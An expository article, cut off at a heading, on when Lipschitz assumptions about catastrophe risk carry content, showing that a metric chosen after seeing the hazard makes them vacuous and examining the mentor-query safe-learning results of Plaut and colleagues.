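# When a Lipschitz Assumption About Catastrophe Says Anything: Fixing the Metric Independently

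## What a Lipschitz assumption about catastrophe says and why it is made

In learning theory, a Lipschitz assumption about catastrophe is the claim that similar situations carry similar risk. The probability that an action ends in disaster can vary between situations only at a limited rate, so a very small change in the situation cannot turn a harmless action into a deadly one. The assumption is named after the nineteenth-century German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, whose condition on functions is used to rule out sudden jumps.

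*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses "catastrophe" to mean any error that nobody can repair afterwards. A self-driving car, for example, cannot make up for a crash by driving well later. The definition ignores the scale of the harm, so it covers both a fatal slip by a surgical robot and an attack on a power grid. Anyone who wants to prove that a learning system will avoid such errors has to assume something about how the risk in one situation relates to the risk in another. The Lipschitz assumption is a popular choice because it requires little more than a way to measure how far apart two situations are.

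### Why trial and error is not enough

An algorithm that learns by trial and error tries the available actions, observes the reward from each, and shifts towards the better ones. Theorists judge it by its regret, the gap between the reward a good policy would have collected and the reward the agent collected. The usual theorem shows that average regret per step falls to zero over time. An agent can meet this guarantee and still make many serious mistakes early, because a long enough run of good steps afterwards brings the average down.

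The dilution depends on an assumption about the environment. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) lists the usual forms of this assumption, each of which in effect rules out catastrophe: no single action can cause more than a fixed loss on average, the environment resets the agent at intervals, or the agent can get from any state to any other.

The "Heaven or Hell" problem shows what goes wrong without such an assumption. An agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, neither can be undone, and nothing in the agent's experience indicates which is which. If Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0, an agent that chooses by coin toss loses, on average, half the reward it could have had, however long it runs, so its average regret never shrinks. A cleverer rule does no better, because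 there is always a second environment with the two outcomes swapped, and the agent cannot tell the two environments apart until it has chosen. In an older version, from *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the first action fixes every later reward at 1 or at 0. In Liaw and Plaut's variant, one action leads to unlimited gains and the other to unlimited losses, so there is no limit to how much a wrong guess can lose.

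Given a third action, "do nothing", the agent could avoid Hell by always choosing it, but then it would never reach Heaven and would have learned nothing.

One response is to score the agent only on what it does from its present position onwards. An agent in Hell then scores perfectly, since every action there is as good as every other. Plaut and colleagues point out this consequence, and it is a good reason to distrust the scoring rule. A related standard, asymptotic optimality, requires only that the agent's behaviour become as good as possible in the long run from wherever it finds itself. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that agents meeting this standard must keep trying everything, in any environment that does not permanently give them near-maximal reward. Every conceivable event then eventually happens, or the agent becomes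 unable to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either dies or becomes unable to destroy itself, which the paper calls incapacitation.

The other responses bring in information from outside. A designer can tell the agent beforehand which actions are dangerous, or the agent can ask a supervisor, called the mentor, who shows what he or she would do. This information is not enough by itself, because a real agent rarely meets exactly the same situation twice, and an answer about one situation helps in another only if some assumption connects them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers the extreme case in which there is no such assumption. The agent could then be in an environment where any departure from the mentor's action makes catastrophe certain, so it must make no mistakes. The paper shows that this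 is impossible even under conditions in which ordinary learning succeeds.

So some assumption has to link the situations the agent has information about to those it has none about. Bayesian inference could provide this link by having the agent start with a probability distribution over possible worlds and update it. But the true world, or something near it, must be among those the agent considers, and the updating must be feasible to compute, which it often isn't in a complex environment. A Lipschitz assumption needs only a distance between situations and a Lipschitz constant. It also agrees with ordinary judgement in many cases. For example, a doctor who knows the cancer risk of a 3 mm spot on an X-ray has a fair idea of the risk of a 3.1 mm spot.

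### Risk functions, distances and the Lipschitz condition

Let X be the set of situations in which one fixed action, such as switching on a machine, could be taken. The risk function f gives the probability f(x) that taking the action in situation x causes a catastrophe. Some papers instead use the payoff μ(x) = 1 − f(x), the probability of avoiding catastrophe. Either function can be used, because the payoffs of two situations differ by the same amount as their risks.

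A metric d assigns a distance d(x, y) to each pair of situations. Semmes, in *A beginner's guide to analysis on metric spaces*, gives the standard conditions:

- d(x, y) ≥ 0, and d(x, y) = 0 only when x and y are the same point;
- d(x, y) = d(y, x);
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), the triangle inequality, which says that a detour through y is never shorter than the direct way.

A pseudometric (Semmes's word is "semimetric") meets the same conditions as a metric, except that two different points may be at distance zero. If a hospital compares patients by age alone, two forty-year-olds are at distance zero even if only one of them is allergic to a drug.

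The function f is Lipschitz with constant L, relative to d, when

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y) for all x and y in X.

The constant L is the most that the probability of catastrophe can change per unit of distance, so a smaller L is a stronger assumption. With L = 5, two situations at distance 0.01 can differ in risk by at most 0.05. At distance 0.2 or more, the condition rules out nothing, because the permitted difference is at least 1 and probabilities never differ by more than 1. A pseudometric can place distinct points at distance zero, and the condition then requires them to have the same risk. The hospital that measures distance by age is therefore assuming that the drug is equally dangerous to both of its forty-year-olds.

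The last definition, the covering number, measures the size of the space. A ball of radius r around a point consists of all points within distance r of it. *Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits* (2025) defines the covering number at radius r as the smallest number of such balls that together cover the whole space. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook on repeated choice between uncertain options, counts sets of limited diameter instead of balls, where the diameter is the largest distance between two points of the set. Either way, the covering number is how many well-placed points are needed for every point in the space to be close to one of them.

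### What one observation certifies

Suppose that someone has established that the risk at x₀ is zero, and that the people responsible will tolerate a risk of at most τ. The Lipschitz condition then gives, for any other situation x,

f(x) ≤ f(x₀) + L · d(x₀, x) = L · d(x₀, x).

The right-hand side is at most τ whenever d(x₀, x) ≤ τ/L. One observation therefore certifies every point within distance τ/L of x₀, including points nobody has examined.

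Engineers use this step in practice. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, study algorithms that tune the settings of a controller or a medical therapy on the real machine or patient, where a bad setting does damage. Their functions measure performance, which must not fall below a threshold h, so the inequality is reversed. A new setting x′ counts as safe if some setting x already known to be safe satisfies ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h, where ℓ(x) is a lower bound on the performance at x, used instead of the exact value because measurements are noisy. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest getting L from physical knowledge of the machine or a detailed simulation of it.

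A small example makes the arithmetic concrete. A machine has a dial with 1,000 settings, numbered from 1 to 1,000 and spaced 0.001 apart. The distance between two settings is the distance between their marks on the dial. Assume that risk is Lipschitz with L = 5 per unit of dial distance, and that the operator tolerates a risk of 0.05 each time the machine runs. (For a real catastrophe that would be reckless, since a machine that runs a hundred times at that risk has less than one chance in a hundred of getting through. The number keeps the sums easy.)

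A query that finds zero risk certifies every setting within 0.05/5 = 0.01 of the one queried. That covers 21 settings, the one queried and ten on each side. A query at setting 11 therefore certifies settings 1 to 21, the next query, at 32, certifies 22 to 42, and so on. Forty-seven queries can certify at most 47 × 21 = 987 settings, so a 48th is needed for the remaining thirteen. So the covering number of the dial at radius 0.01 is 48, and 48 queries certify all 1,000 settings if every query finds zero risk.

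If a query returns a risk of 0.02, only 0.03 of the tolerance remains, so the certified radius shrinks to 0.006 and the query covers 13 settings instead of 21. If it returns 0.10, the same inequality implies that every setting closer than 0.01 has a risk above 0.05, which rules out 19 settings.

A query in this example returns the risk itself, as an engineer's stress calculation might. Running the machine once without an accident gives much weaker evidence, since a setting with a risk of 0.05 causes no accident nineteen times in twenty. Plaut and colleagues build their model around the difficulty that in the real world one sees whether a catastrophe occurred but never its probability.

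The count also depends on being able to query any setting. Suppose the operator can learn a setting's risk only by running the machine at that setting, perhaps with a sensor that measures the strain. The operator must then begin at a setting already known to be safe and choose each new trial from the settings certified so far. A trial at the edge of the certified stretch extends it by ten settings, where a freely placed query would have added 21. The first safe setting certifies 21 settings, including itself, so the operator needs at least 98 further trials to reach the other 979. Some regions may stay out of reach altogether. Liaw and Plaut prove a result of this kind for an agent that knows only that acting is beneficial at one point, the origin. If every situation the agent meets lies far from the origin, two reward functions can agree at the origin, both satisfy the Lipschitz condition,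 and still require opposite behaviour in all of those situations. The agent cannot safely tell them apart, and no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret falls to zero.

The savings also shrink quickly as the description of a situation grows. If the machine has a second dial of the same kind, and the distance between two settings is the larger of the two dial differences, there are a million combinations. One query covers a 21 by 21 square, so the covering number is 48 × 48 = 2,304. With a third dial, it is 110,592.

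### Whose distance?

Every number in the example depends on the dial distance, which determined the radius of 0.01 and therefore the 21 settings and the 48 queries. The constant L = 5 is also meaningless without it, because only the product L · d enters the condition. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* absorbs the constant into the metric, since five times the dial distance with L = 1 is the same assumption as the dial distance with L = 5. The metric is given as part of the problem statement. In that textbook, the rewards satisfy a Lipschitz condition relative to "some known metric", and the central assumption of Fiedler and colleagues likewise starts with a set that already has a metric.

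But the manufacturer chose where to put the marks on the dial, and the hazard may depend on something else. Suppose the machine resonates at setting 500 and shakes itself to pieces, while every other setting is safe. All 48 queries would return zero risk, and the one at setting 494 would certify settings 484 to 504, including the fatal one. The reasoning would be valid, but the assumption would be false, because the risk climbs from 0 to 1 over a dial distance of 0.001. That takes a constant of 1,000, and the operator assumed 5. This risk function would be Lipschitz with constant 5 under some other distance, since one can always build a distance from the risk function itself, but the count of 48 queries was calculated from the dial distance and would not carry over. The operator therefore needs a reason for using the dial distance.

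## Does the assumption exclude any risk function?

An assumption is vacuous if every possible risk function satisfies it. Such an assumption can't show that an untried setting is safe, because some risk function fits every observation so far and still makes that setting fatal. The claim that the risk of catastrophe is Lipschitz under some distance is provably vacuous.

### A distance built from the risk function

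Take any risk function f, however erratic, and let the distance between two situations be the difference between their risks:

d_f(x, y) = |f(x) − f(y)|.

This is the induced pseudometric. It is never negative, it is zero between a situation and itself, and it stays the same when x and y trade places. The triangle inequality follows from the same inequality for ordinary numbers:

|f(x) − f(z)| = |(f(x) − f(y)) + (f(y) − f(z))| ≤ |f(x) − f(y)| + |f(y) − f(z)|.

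In general d_f is not a metric, because two different situations with the same risk lie at distance zero.

Under d_f, the function f is Lipschitz with constant 1, because the condition requires |f(x) − f(y)| to be at most d_f(x, y), and the two are equal. This holds for every risk function, since the argument assumes only that f assigns a number to every situation.

Semmes gives the general version, in which f maps into any space that has a distance of its own. He also restates the Lipschitz condition in a form that helps in judging assumptions: f is Lipschitz with constant L under a distance d exactly when

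d_f(x, y) ≤ L · d(x, y) for all x and y.

This only renames the left-hand side of the old condition, but it shows that a Lipschitz assumption compares two distances. Whoever makes the assumption chooses d, and the hazard determines d_f. If they may choose d after seeing f, d = d_f always satisfies the condition.

In the earlier example of a machine that shakes itself to pieces at setting 500, d_f puts the 999 safe settings at distance 0 from one another and at distance 1 from setting 500. If setting 500 were the only safe one and the other 999 were fatal, d_f would be the same. An operator who claims only that "a suitable distance" makes the risk Lipschitz would be right about both machines, so nobody could use the claim to tell them apart.

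### Stricter demands on the distance

Requiring a true metric does not exclude any risk function either. d_f is not always a true metric, because it can assign distance zero to different situations. But if d is any metric on the situations, such as the dial distance, then d + d_f is also a metric, since it is zero only where d is zero. f is still 1-Lipschitz under this metric because d_f never exceeds d + d_f. The added term can be arbitrarily small, such as a millionth of the dial distance.

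*All iterated function systems are Lipschitz up to an equivalent metric* (Popławski, 2024) uses the same device on a harder problem. Its functions map a space to itself, so one metric has to measure both the inputs and the outputs, and any change to it alters both sides of the inequality. Popławski starts with a metric d that never exceeds 1 and, for every n ≥ 1, adds the distance under d between the two points after n applications of the map, divided by (1 + ε)ⁿ. This gives any continuous map a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + ε. A risk function needs only one added term, because its outputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and changing the metric on its inputs doesn't change the distance between them.

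A stricter author could also specify which sequences of situations converge. Two metrics are compatible if the same sequences converge to the same points under both. Suppose the new metric has to be compatible with d, and let x₁, x₂, x₃, … be a sequence that converges to x under d. Its distance from x under d + d_f is

d(xₙ, x) + |f(xₙ) − f(x)|,

and this shrinks to zero exactly when f(xₙ) approaches f(x). So d + d_f is compatible with d if and only if f is continuous. In the other direction, any function that is Lipschitz under a compatible metric is continuous. The demand therefore leaves the assumption that f is continuous and nothing more.

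Continuity excludes no risk function on the dial with 1,000 separate settings, because a sequence of settings converges only if it eventually stays at one setting. On a dial that turns smoothly, continuity excludes a risk that jumps from 0 to 1 at a point, but it permits one that climbs from 0 to 1 within a billionth of a unit, which is no safer.

A stricter requirement is that the new metric preserve uniform closeness. *Topics in Random Matrices and Statistical Machine Learning* (2018) proves that if f is uniformly continuous, some uniformly equivalent metric makes it 1-Lipschitz. A function is uniformly continuous if, for each tolerated change in its value, there is one distance, the same everywhere in the space, within which the value changes by no more than that. Two metrics are uniformly equivalent if pairs that are close under one are close under the other, again by a standard that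 holds everywhere. Requiring uniform equivalence excludes a few more functions, such as a risk that swings between 0 and 1 faster and faster as a setting approaches zero without reaching it. The climb within a billionth of a unit is uniformly continuous, so it is still allowed.

Finally, the author could require the new metric to be at most C times the old metric d, for some number C. If f is Lipschitz with constant L under the new metric, it is then Lipschitz with constant L · C under d. If C can be any number, the author has assumed only that f is Lipschitz under d with some constant.

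### Leaving the constant free

On a finite set, every risk function is Lipschitz under every metric if the constant has no upper limit. Risks differ by at most 1, so a constant of 1 divided by the smallest distance between two distinct points is always large enough. On the dial that distance is 0.001, so every risk function is Lipschitz with L = 1,000.

Suppose the machine is fatal at settings 400 to 410 and harmless at the other 989. The risk climbs from 0 to 1 between settings 399 and 400, which are 0.001 apart, so the smallest Lipschitz constant that fits is L = 1,000. With the earlier tolerance of 0.05, a query that finds zero risk certifies every setting within 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. The nearest setting is twenty times as far away, so each query certifies only the setting queried, and the operator has to query all 1,000.

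An assumption can exclude some risk functions and still be useless to the operator. Any L below 1,000 excludes the machine with the fatal band, but certifying a neighbouring setting at this tolerance requires an L of 50 or less, since 50 · 0.001 = 0.05. With L = 400, zero risk at one setting limits the risk at the next to 0.4, which is informative but too high a bound to justify running the machine.

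On a smooth dial, leaving L free does exclude some continuous functions. The square root is one, because near zero it rises more steeply than any straight line. Yet no set of queries certifies anything. Suppose the operator has queried finitely many settings, all with zero risk, and let x be an unqueried setting at distance r from the nearest of them. The function

g(y) = max(0, 1 − d(x, y)/r)

is 1 at x and 0 at every queried setting. It is Lipschitz with constant 1/r, by two facts that Semmes records: the distance to a fixed point is a 1-Lipschitz function, and the larger of two Lipschitz functions is Lipschitz with the larger of their constants. So g satisfies the assumption, agrees with every observation and makes x fatal. Since g is also uniformly continuous, the same example defeats the demands about convergence and uniform closeness.

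Specifying L does not help unless the unit of distance is also specified, because the bound depends only on the product L · d. Semmes uses this tradeoff for paths in *Happy fractals and some aspects of analysis on metric spaces*, where one can lower the Lipschitz constant by stretching the interval on which the path is defined. A paper that assumes L = 1 but does not fix the scale of the metric therefore leaves L free.

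Requiring that no two points be more than a distance of 1 apart doesn't help either. Suppose we multiply the dial distance by 1,000 and replace every value above 1 with 1. The new metric meets the requirement, but any two different settings, even neighbours, are now at distance 1, so every risk function on the dial is 1-Lipschitz.

### The discrete metric

That construction ends with the discrete metric, which is 1 between any two different points and 0 between a point and itself. Under this metric, every risk function on any set is 1-Lipschitz, because two probabilities never differ by more than 1. Zero risk in one situation therefore implies only that the risk elsewhere is at most 1, which is true of any probability.

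Choosing a metric independently of the hazard is not enough to give the Lipschitz assumption content. The discrete metric can be defined without any knowledge of the machine, yet the assumption is still vacuous under it.

The table compares the three distances for the machine that is fatal at settings 400 to 410, with a tolerance of 0.05. The dial distance appears twice, once with the operator's original constant and once with a constant large enough for this hazard.

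| Distance | L | Risk functions excluded | Settings certified by one query that finds zero risk | Queries needed for all 1,000 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial distance | 5 | Those that change by more than 0.005 between neighbouring settings | Up to 21 | 48, if every query finds zero risk |
| Dial distance | 1,000 | None | 1 | 1,000 |
| Discrete metric | 1 | None | 1 | 1,000 |
| d_f | 1 | None, since every risk function has its own d_f | 989 | 2 |

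With L = 5, the assumption is false for this machine. The operator would find this out because two of the 48 queries happen to fall at settings 389 and 410. These settings are 0.021 apart, so L = 5 allows their values to differ by at most 0.105, but the queries return 0 and 1. The queries would have missed the single fatal setting in the earlier example because it lay between two of them.

The count for d_f is the most attractive in the table but the least usable. One query inside the fatal band and one outside it determine the risk at every setting. To place them, though, the operator must already know which settings belong together, which is nearly all there is to know about the hazard. The count would also be low for any other risk function used to define the distance, because risks lie between 0 and 1. At most 20 balls of radius 0.05 therefore cover the whole space under d_f, whether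 the dial has a thousand settings or a trillion. If a safety argument has such a bound without using any knowledge of the machine, its distance was almost certainly defined using the hazard itself.

### One metric for a whole class of risk functions

The vacuous claim is "for every risk function f there is a distance d under which f is Lipschitz". A claim with content is "there is a distance d under which every f in the class F is Lipschitz", where F is a limited class of risk functions that includes the true one. In the second claim, d is chosen first, and the same d must work for every f in F.

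A family of spikes on a smooth dial from 0 to 1 shows the difference between choosing a metric for each risk function and choosing one metric for all of them. For each whole number k from 2 upwards, let fₖ(x) = max(0, 1 − k · |x − 0.5|). The risk is 1 at the midpoint and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/k on either side. Each fₖ is continuous, so each is 1-Lipschitz under some metric compatible with the dial distance. But no single compatible metric works for all of them. Under any compatible metric, the distance between 0.5 and 0.5 + 1/k must shrink to zero as k grows. For every fₖ to be 1-Lipschitz, that distance must stay at least 1, because fₖ drops from 1 to 0 between those points.

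Gołębiowski (2024), in *Remetrizing dynamical systems to control distances of points in time*, states the exact condition, which he describes as well known. Some compatible metric makes every function in a family 1-Lipschitz if and only if the family is equicontinuous. This means that for each point and each tolerance, the point has a neighbourhood in which no function in the family changes by more than the tolerance. The family of spikes is not equicontinuous at the midpoint. A finite family of continuous functions always is, as Popławski notes for maps from a space to itself, so an author with a finite list of suspected hazards can find a metric that admits the whole list.

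If nobody has fixed which sequences converge, there is a direct recipe for the metric. Define

d_F(x, y) = the supremum of |f(x) − f(y)| over all f in F,

where the supremum is the smallest number that none of the differences exceeds. For two situations, d_F is the largest gap in risk that the class permits between them. It satisfies the triangle inequality because, for each f in F,

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ |f(x) − f(y)| + |f(y) − f(z)| ≤ d_F(x, y) + d_F(y, z),

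and a bound that holds for every f also holds for the supremum. *Coalgebraic Behavioral Metrics* (2017) proves the general fact that the supremum of any collection of pseudometrics, taken pair by pair, is again a pseudometric.

If F contains a single function f, then d_F is d_f. If F contains every risk function, then for any two situations some function in F assigns risk 0 to one and risk 1 to the other, so d_F is the discrete metric. If F consists of all risk functions on the dial that change by at most 0.005 from one setting to the next, then d_F is five times the dial distance, capped at 1. The operator's assumption is that the risk function belongs to this last class.

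In *Hennessy-Milner Theorems via Galois Connections*, Beohar, Gurke and colleagues (2022) use d_F to compare the states of a system by the values that logical formulas take in them. They observe that d_F is the least pseudometric under which every function in F is 1-Lipschitz. Any d that admits the class must be at least as large as d_f for each f in F, and so at least as large as d_F. They also study the reverse step, collecting all the functions that are 1-Lipschitz under a given pseudometric d. *Metric Learning via Maximizing the Lipschitz Margin Ratio* (2018) calls such a collection the Lipschitz set.

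If d is a pseudometric with no distance above 1 and F is the class of its Lipschitz functions, then d_F equals d. By definition, no function in F changes by more than d(x, y) between x and y, and the function that gives each situation its distance from x changes by exactly that much. So two different pseudometrics of this kind always admit different classes, and choosing a metric amounts to choosing a class of risk functions. Larger distances admit a larger class, which makes the assumption weaker.

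The other round trip, from a class to its d_F and back to a class, can lose information. Suppose the operator knows that the machine has exactly one fatal band, eleven settings wide, but doesn't know where it is. The band must contain a multiple of 11, so querying settings 11, 22, 33 and so on up to 990 is certain to hit it within 90 queries. Four more queries find its edge by repeated halving. But for any two settings, some position of the band covers one and misses the other, so d_F is the discrete metric. An operator who expresses this knowledge as a Lipschitz assumption loses all of it and needs 1,000 queries again.

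According to Beohar and colleagues, the assumption admits exactly the functions that can be computed from the members of F by an operation that never increases differences, such as taking the larger of two risks or replacing f by 1 − f. When F contains only f, the assumption also admits 1 − f, which describes a machine with the safe and fatal settings swapped.

So the assumption is vacuous only if d_f can change with f. If someone fixes the d_f of the machine with the fatal band and uses it for all risk functions, the assumption becomes extremely strong, because it permits only functions that are constant across settings 400 to 410 and constant across all other settings.

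The order of the two choices also matters when reading published assumptions. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that if the agent in situation x takes the action the mentor would take in another situation x′, the payoff differs from that of the mentor's action for x by at most L times the distance between x and x′. An embedding describes each situation by n numbers, and the distance is the ordinary one between the resulting points in n-dimensional space. They remark that the condition only needs to hold for some embedding.

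The remark that a suitable embedding exists does not, by itself, exclude anything. Number the mentor's possible actions, and add to any description of a situation one more coordinate, the number of the action the mentor takes there. If the mentor takes the same action in two situations, using the action from one in the other leaves the payoff unchanged. If the actions differ, the situations are at least 1 apart, and payoffs never differ by more than 1. Every mentor and every payoff function therefore satisfies local generalization with L = 1 under some embedding. The formal model of Plaut and colleagues instead fixes the embedding first, treating situations as points in n-dimensional space, and its guarantees then hold simultaneously for all payoff functions that meet the condition there. Someone who cites the result for a real system therefore has to defend a particular embedding, not just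 observe that one exists.

### Building a metric from known bounds

If the class comes first, the author needs a way to derive a metric from knowledge about the hazard. Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal (2013), in *Bandits and experts in metric spaces*, give one for a learner that repeatedly chooses from a large set of options. One of their examples is a website that picks among thousands of banner ads to maximize clicks. The website cannot test each ad separately, but someone has sorted the ads into categories and subcategories, and ads in the same subcategory should do about equally well.

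The starting point is a list of prior constraints. For some pairs of options, though not necessarily all, the list gives a number δ(x, y) that the difference in payoff cannot exceed:

|μ(x) − μ(y)| ≤ δ(x, y).

Here μ is the expected payoff of an option, a number between 0 and 1. Each chain of listed pairs connecting options x and y has a length, the sum of its δ values, and the distance D(x, y) is the infimum of these lengths over all such chains. If no chain connects two options, the list gives no bound between them, and one can set the distance to 1.

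The condition |μ(x) − μ(y)| ≤ D(x, y) for all pairs is equivalent to the original list, so using D assumes nothing beyond the list. If μ obeys the list, its total change along a chain is at most the sum of the δ values. This holds for every chain, including the one with the smallest sum. Conversely, a listed pair is itself a chain of one step, so D never exceeds δ on it. The earlier version, *Multi-Armed Bandits in Metric Spaces* (Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal, 2008), adds in a footnote that D is strictly a pseudometric, since two different options can be at distance zero. Semmes describes the same construction for an arbitrary table of distances and shows that it produces the largest pseudometric that nowhere exceeds the table.

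On the dial, let the list contain the 999 pairs of neighbouring settings, each with δ = 0.005. The chain with the smallest total δ between two settings runs straight along the dial, so D is five times the dial distance. Now suppose an engineer knows that the machine changes gear between settings 399 and 400 and again between 410 and 411, but not which gear is dangerous. The engineer should then remove those two pairs from the list. This splits the dial into three unconnected stretches of 399, 11 and 590 settings. Since each query covers up to 21 settings, the stretches take 19, 1 and 29 queries, or 49 in all. The machine that is fatal from 400 to 410 satisfies the revised assumption, and the 49 queries identify the dangerous gear. The query at setting 405 returns a risk of 1, which implies a risk of at least 0.975 throughout that gear. The original assumption needed 48 queries but was false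 for this machine. The revised one is true and needs only one more query, and the engineer can make the revision using knowledge of the gears, without knowing anything about accidents.

The construction can also show that a list is stronger than it looks. Suppose an author assumes that risk differs between two settings by at most the square of their dial distance. Applied directly to settings 1 and 1,000, this permits a difference of 0.998, which is almost no restriction. Applied to each of the 999 steps between them, it permits only 0.001² = 0.000001 per step, so risk varies by less than 0.001 across the whole dial, and a single query gives the risk at every setting to within 0.001. On the real line the steps can be arbitrarily short, so the sum falls to zero and, as Semmes notes, only constant functions satisfy a condition of this kind.

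Combining two assumptions can have the same effect. *Coalgebraic Behavioral Metrics* notes that the largest pseudometric lying below two others can give a pair of points a smaller distance than either of the two does. Suppose one doctor claims that a drug's risk depends only on a patient's age, and another that it depends only on weight. Each claim gives a pseudometric. The first puts a light patient of forty at distance zero from a heavy patient of forty, and the second puts that heavy patient at distance zero from a heavy patient of sixty, so the combined distance between the first patient and the last is zero. If both claims are true, and there are patients with every combination of age and weight, the drug is equally dangerous to everyone.

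The triangle inequality contributes little here. Kleinberg and colleagues report that the analysis of their main algorithm still holds when the similarity function violates the inequality, and that it needs the Lipschitz bound only for pairs that include the best available option. The bounds on particular pairs determine which functions the assumption excludes, and someone has to supply those bounds. In their formal problem, the algorithm receives the finished metric as input, with a guarantee that the payoff function is Lipschitz in that metric, but it does not receive the payoff function itself.

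## What must the agent be able to compute?

The distance d_f always makes the risk Lipschitz, so assuming only that some such distance exists is trivial. The assumption becomes substantive if the agent must also be able to compute the distance. For d_f, this requirement is so strong that an agent meeting it hardly needs to query anything.

### What access to the induced pseudometric gives away

Suppose an operator knows one setting x₀ with zero risk and owns a device that returns d_f(x, y) for any two settings. Since f(x₀) = 0,

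f(x) = |f(x) − f(x₀)| = d_f(x, x₀).

The device therefore gives the exact risk of every setting, and the operator needs no more queries. The Lipschitz condition alone would give only f(x) ≤ d_f(x, x₀), but the operator also knows that the distance is the induced one, so f(x) = d_f(x, x₀). For the machine that is fatal at settings 400 to 410, suppose the operator has found zero risk at setting 1 and reads a distance of 1 between settings 1 and 405. The risk at setting 405 must then be 1 under d_f, whereas it could be anything under a distance known only to make f Lipschitz. An operator who reads the distances this way needs one query under d_f, rather than the two counted earlier using only the Lipschitz bound.

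If the known risk is not zero, a little ambiguity remains. With a risk of 0.3 at x₀ and a distance of 0.2, the risk at x is either 0.1 or 0.5. Querying one setting whose risk differs from 0.3 resolves this ambiguity for every setting, because a number's distances from two different known numbers determine it.

For a yes-or-no hazard, d_f contains all but one bit of the risk function. Each setting is either harmless or fatal, so a risk function on n settings is a list of n bits, and there are 2ⁿ such lists. The pseudometric d_f records only which settings match each other, so exactly two risk functions, f and 1 − f, share each d_f. There are therefore 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible versions of d_f, and specifying one takes n − 1 bits. On the dial, d_f carries 999 of the 1,000 bits. The last bit determines which of the two groups of settings is fatal, and querying any one setting reveals it.

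Building the device is therefore as hard as the original problem. Anyone who can compute f gets d_f by subtraction, and f can be recovered from d_f by measuring each setting's distance from one harmless setting. A cruder device is no easier to justify. If it is accurate to within 0.01, it gives every risk to within 0.01. If it reports only whether d_f(x, x₀) exceeds the tolerance τ, it still sorts the settings into tolerable and intolerable, which is all the operator wanted to know.

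### Learning from a mentor

The best-developed guarantees that rest on an assumption of this kind come from two papers by Plaut and colleagues. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* ("the conference paper") appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* ("the journal paper") appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

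In the conference paper, an agent faces T situations one after another. At each step it sees the situation x and either takes one of finitely many actions or queries the mentor. The mentor follows a fixed rule π^m, and a query shows the agent the mentor's action π^m(x). The payoff μ_t(x, y) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t by taking action y in situation x, given that no catastrophe has happened before. Because of this condition, the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run, even if the steps are not independent.

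Because payoffs multiply, an agent with a payoff of 0.999 at each of 1,000 steps avoids catastrophe with a probability of only 0.37. Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret as the logarithm of the mentor's product minus the logarithm of the agent's, and require total regret to approach zero as T grows. Ordinary learning theory requires this only of the average regret per step. They also require the fraction of steps on which the agent queries the mentor to approach zero.

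The agent never observes a payoff. When it asks the mentor, it learns which action the mentor takes, and it knows from the start a class of candidate rules that includes the mentor's. The class must have finite VC or Littlestone dimension, two standard measures of how many different patterns of answers a class of rules can produce. If only the VC dimension is finite, the situations must also arrive with some randomness, so that an adversary cannot pick each one exactly. The mentor may make mistakes, but the regret only compares the agent with the mentor, so the guarantee is worthless if the mentor is reckless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that people should perhaps avoid an application altogether if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for it.

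The journal paper adds ordinary rewards and lets actions influence which situations come next. It runs the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting point, so an agent that enters Hell while the mentor enters Heaven has a regret of T − 1. Plaut and colleagues prove that regret in this larger problem is at most T + 1 times a bound on regret in the problem of avoiding catastrophe, when losses in that simpler problem are added instead of multiplied. Both problems use the same algorithm and the same distances, so the agent has to compute the same things in each.

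### What local generalization compares

Local generalization is the inequality

|μ_t(x, π^m(x)) − μ_t(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for all situations x and x′ and all steps t, where ‖x − x′‖ is the ordinary distance between two points in n-dimensional space.

Both payoffs on the left belong to situation x and differ only in the action, whereas a Lipschitz condition compares the same action in two situations. If the mentor takes the same action in x and x′, the left-hand side is zero, so the inequality doesn't limit how the payoff varies between the two situations. A mentor who always takes the same action therefore satisfies local generalization with any payoff function, including one that jumps between 0 and 1 from each situation to the next. The distance only has to separate situations in which swapping the mentor's actions would lower the payoff.

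Plaut and colleagues show how the two conditions are related. Suppose that the payoff of each action is Lipschitz with constant L and that the mentor always takes the best action. Write a for the mentor's action in x, b for the mentor's action in x′, and r for L · ‖x − x′‖. Then

μ(x, b) ≥ μ(x′, b) − r ≥ μ(x′, a) − r ≥ μ(x, a) − 2r.

The outer steps follow from the Lipschitz condition, and the middle step holds because b is the best action in x′. Since a is the best action in x, μ(x, b) cannot exceed μ(x, a), so the two differ by at most 2r. Local generalization therefore holds with constant 2L.

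The proof needs a mentor who always chooses well. Suppose one action is perfectly safe everywhere and another is fatal everywhere. Each action's payoff is the same in every situation, so both payoffs are Lipschitz with any constant. But if the mentor takes the safe action in x and the fatal one in a very close situation x′, borrowing the action from x′ lowers the payoff in x by 1, even though the two situations are almost no distance apart.

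Suppose the two actions on the machine that is fatal at settings 400 to 410 are "run" and "leave off", and leaving it off is always safe. The mentor runs it at the 989 harmless settings and leaves it off at the other eleven. An agent at setting 400 that copies the mentor's action from setting 399 runs the machine and destroys it. The payoff falls by 1 over a dial distance of 0.001, so local generalization under the dial distance requires L = 1,000, as the Lipschitz condition did.

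### The algorithm, step by step

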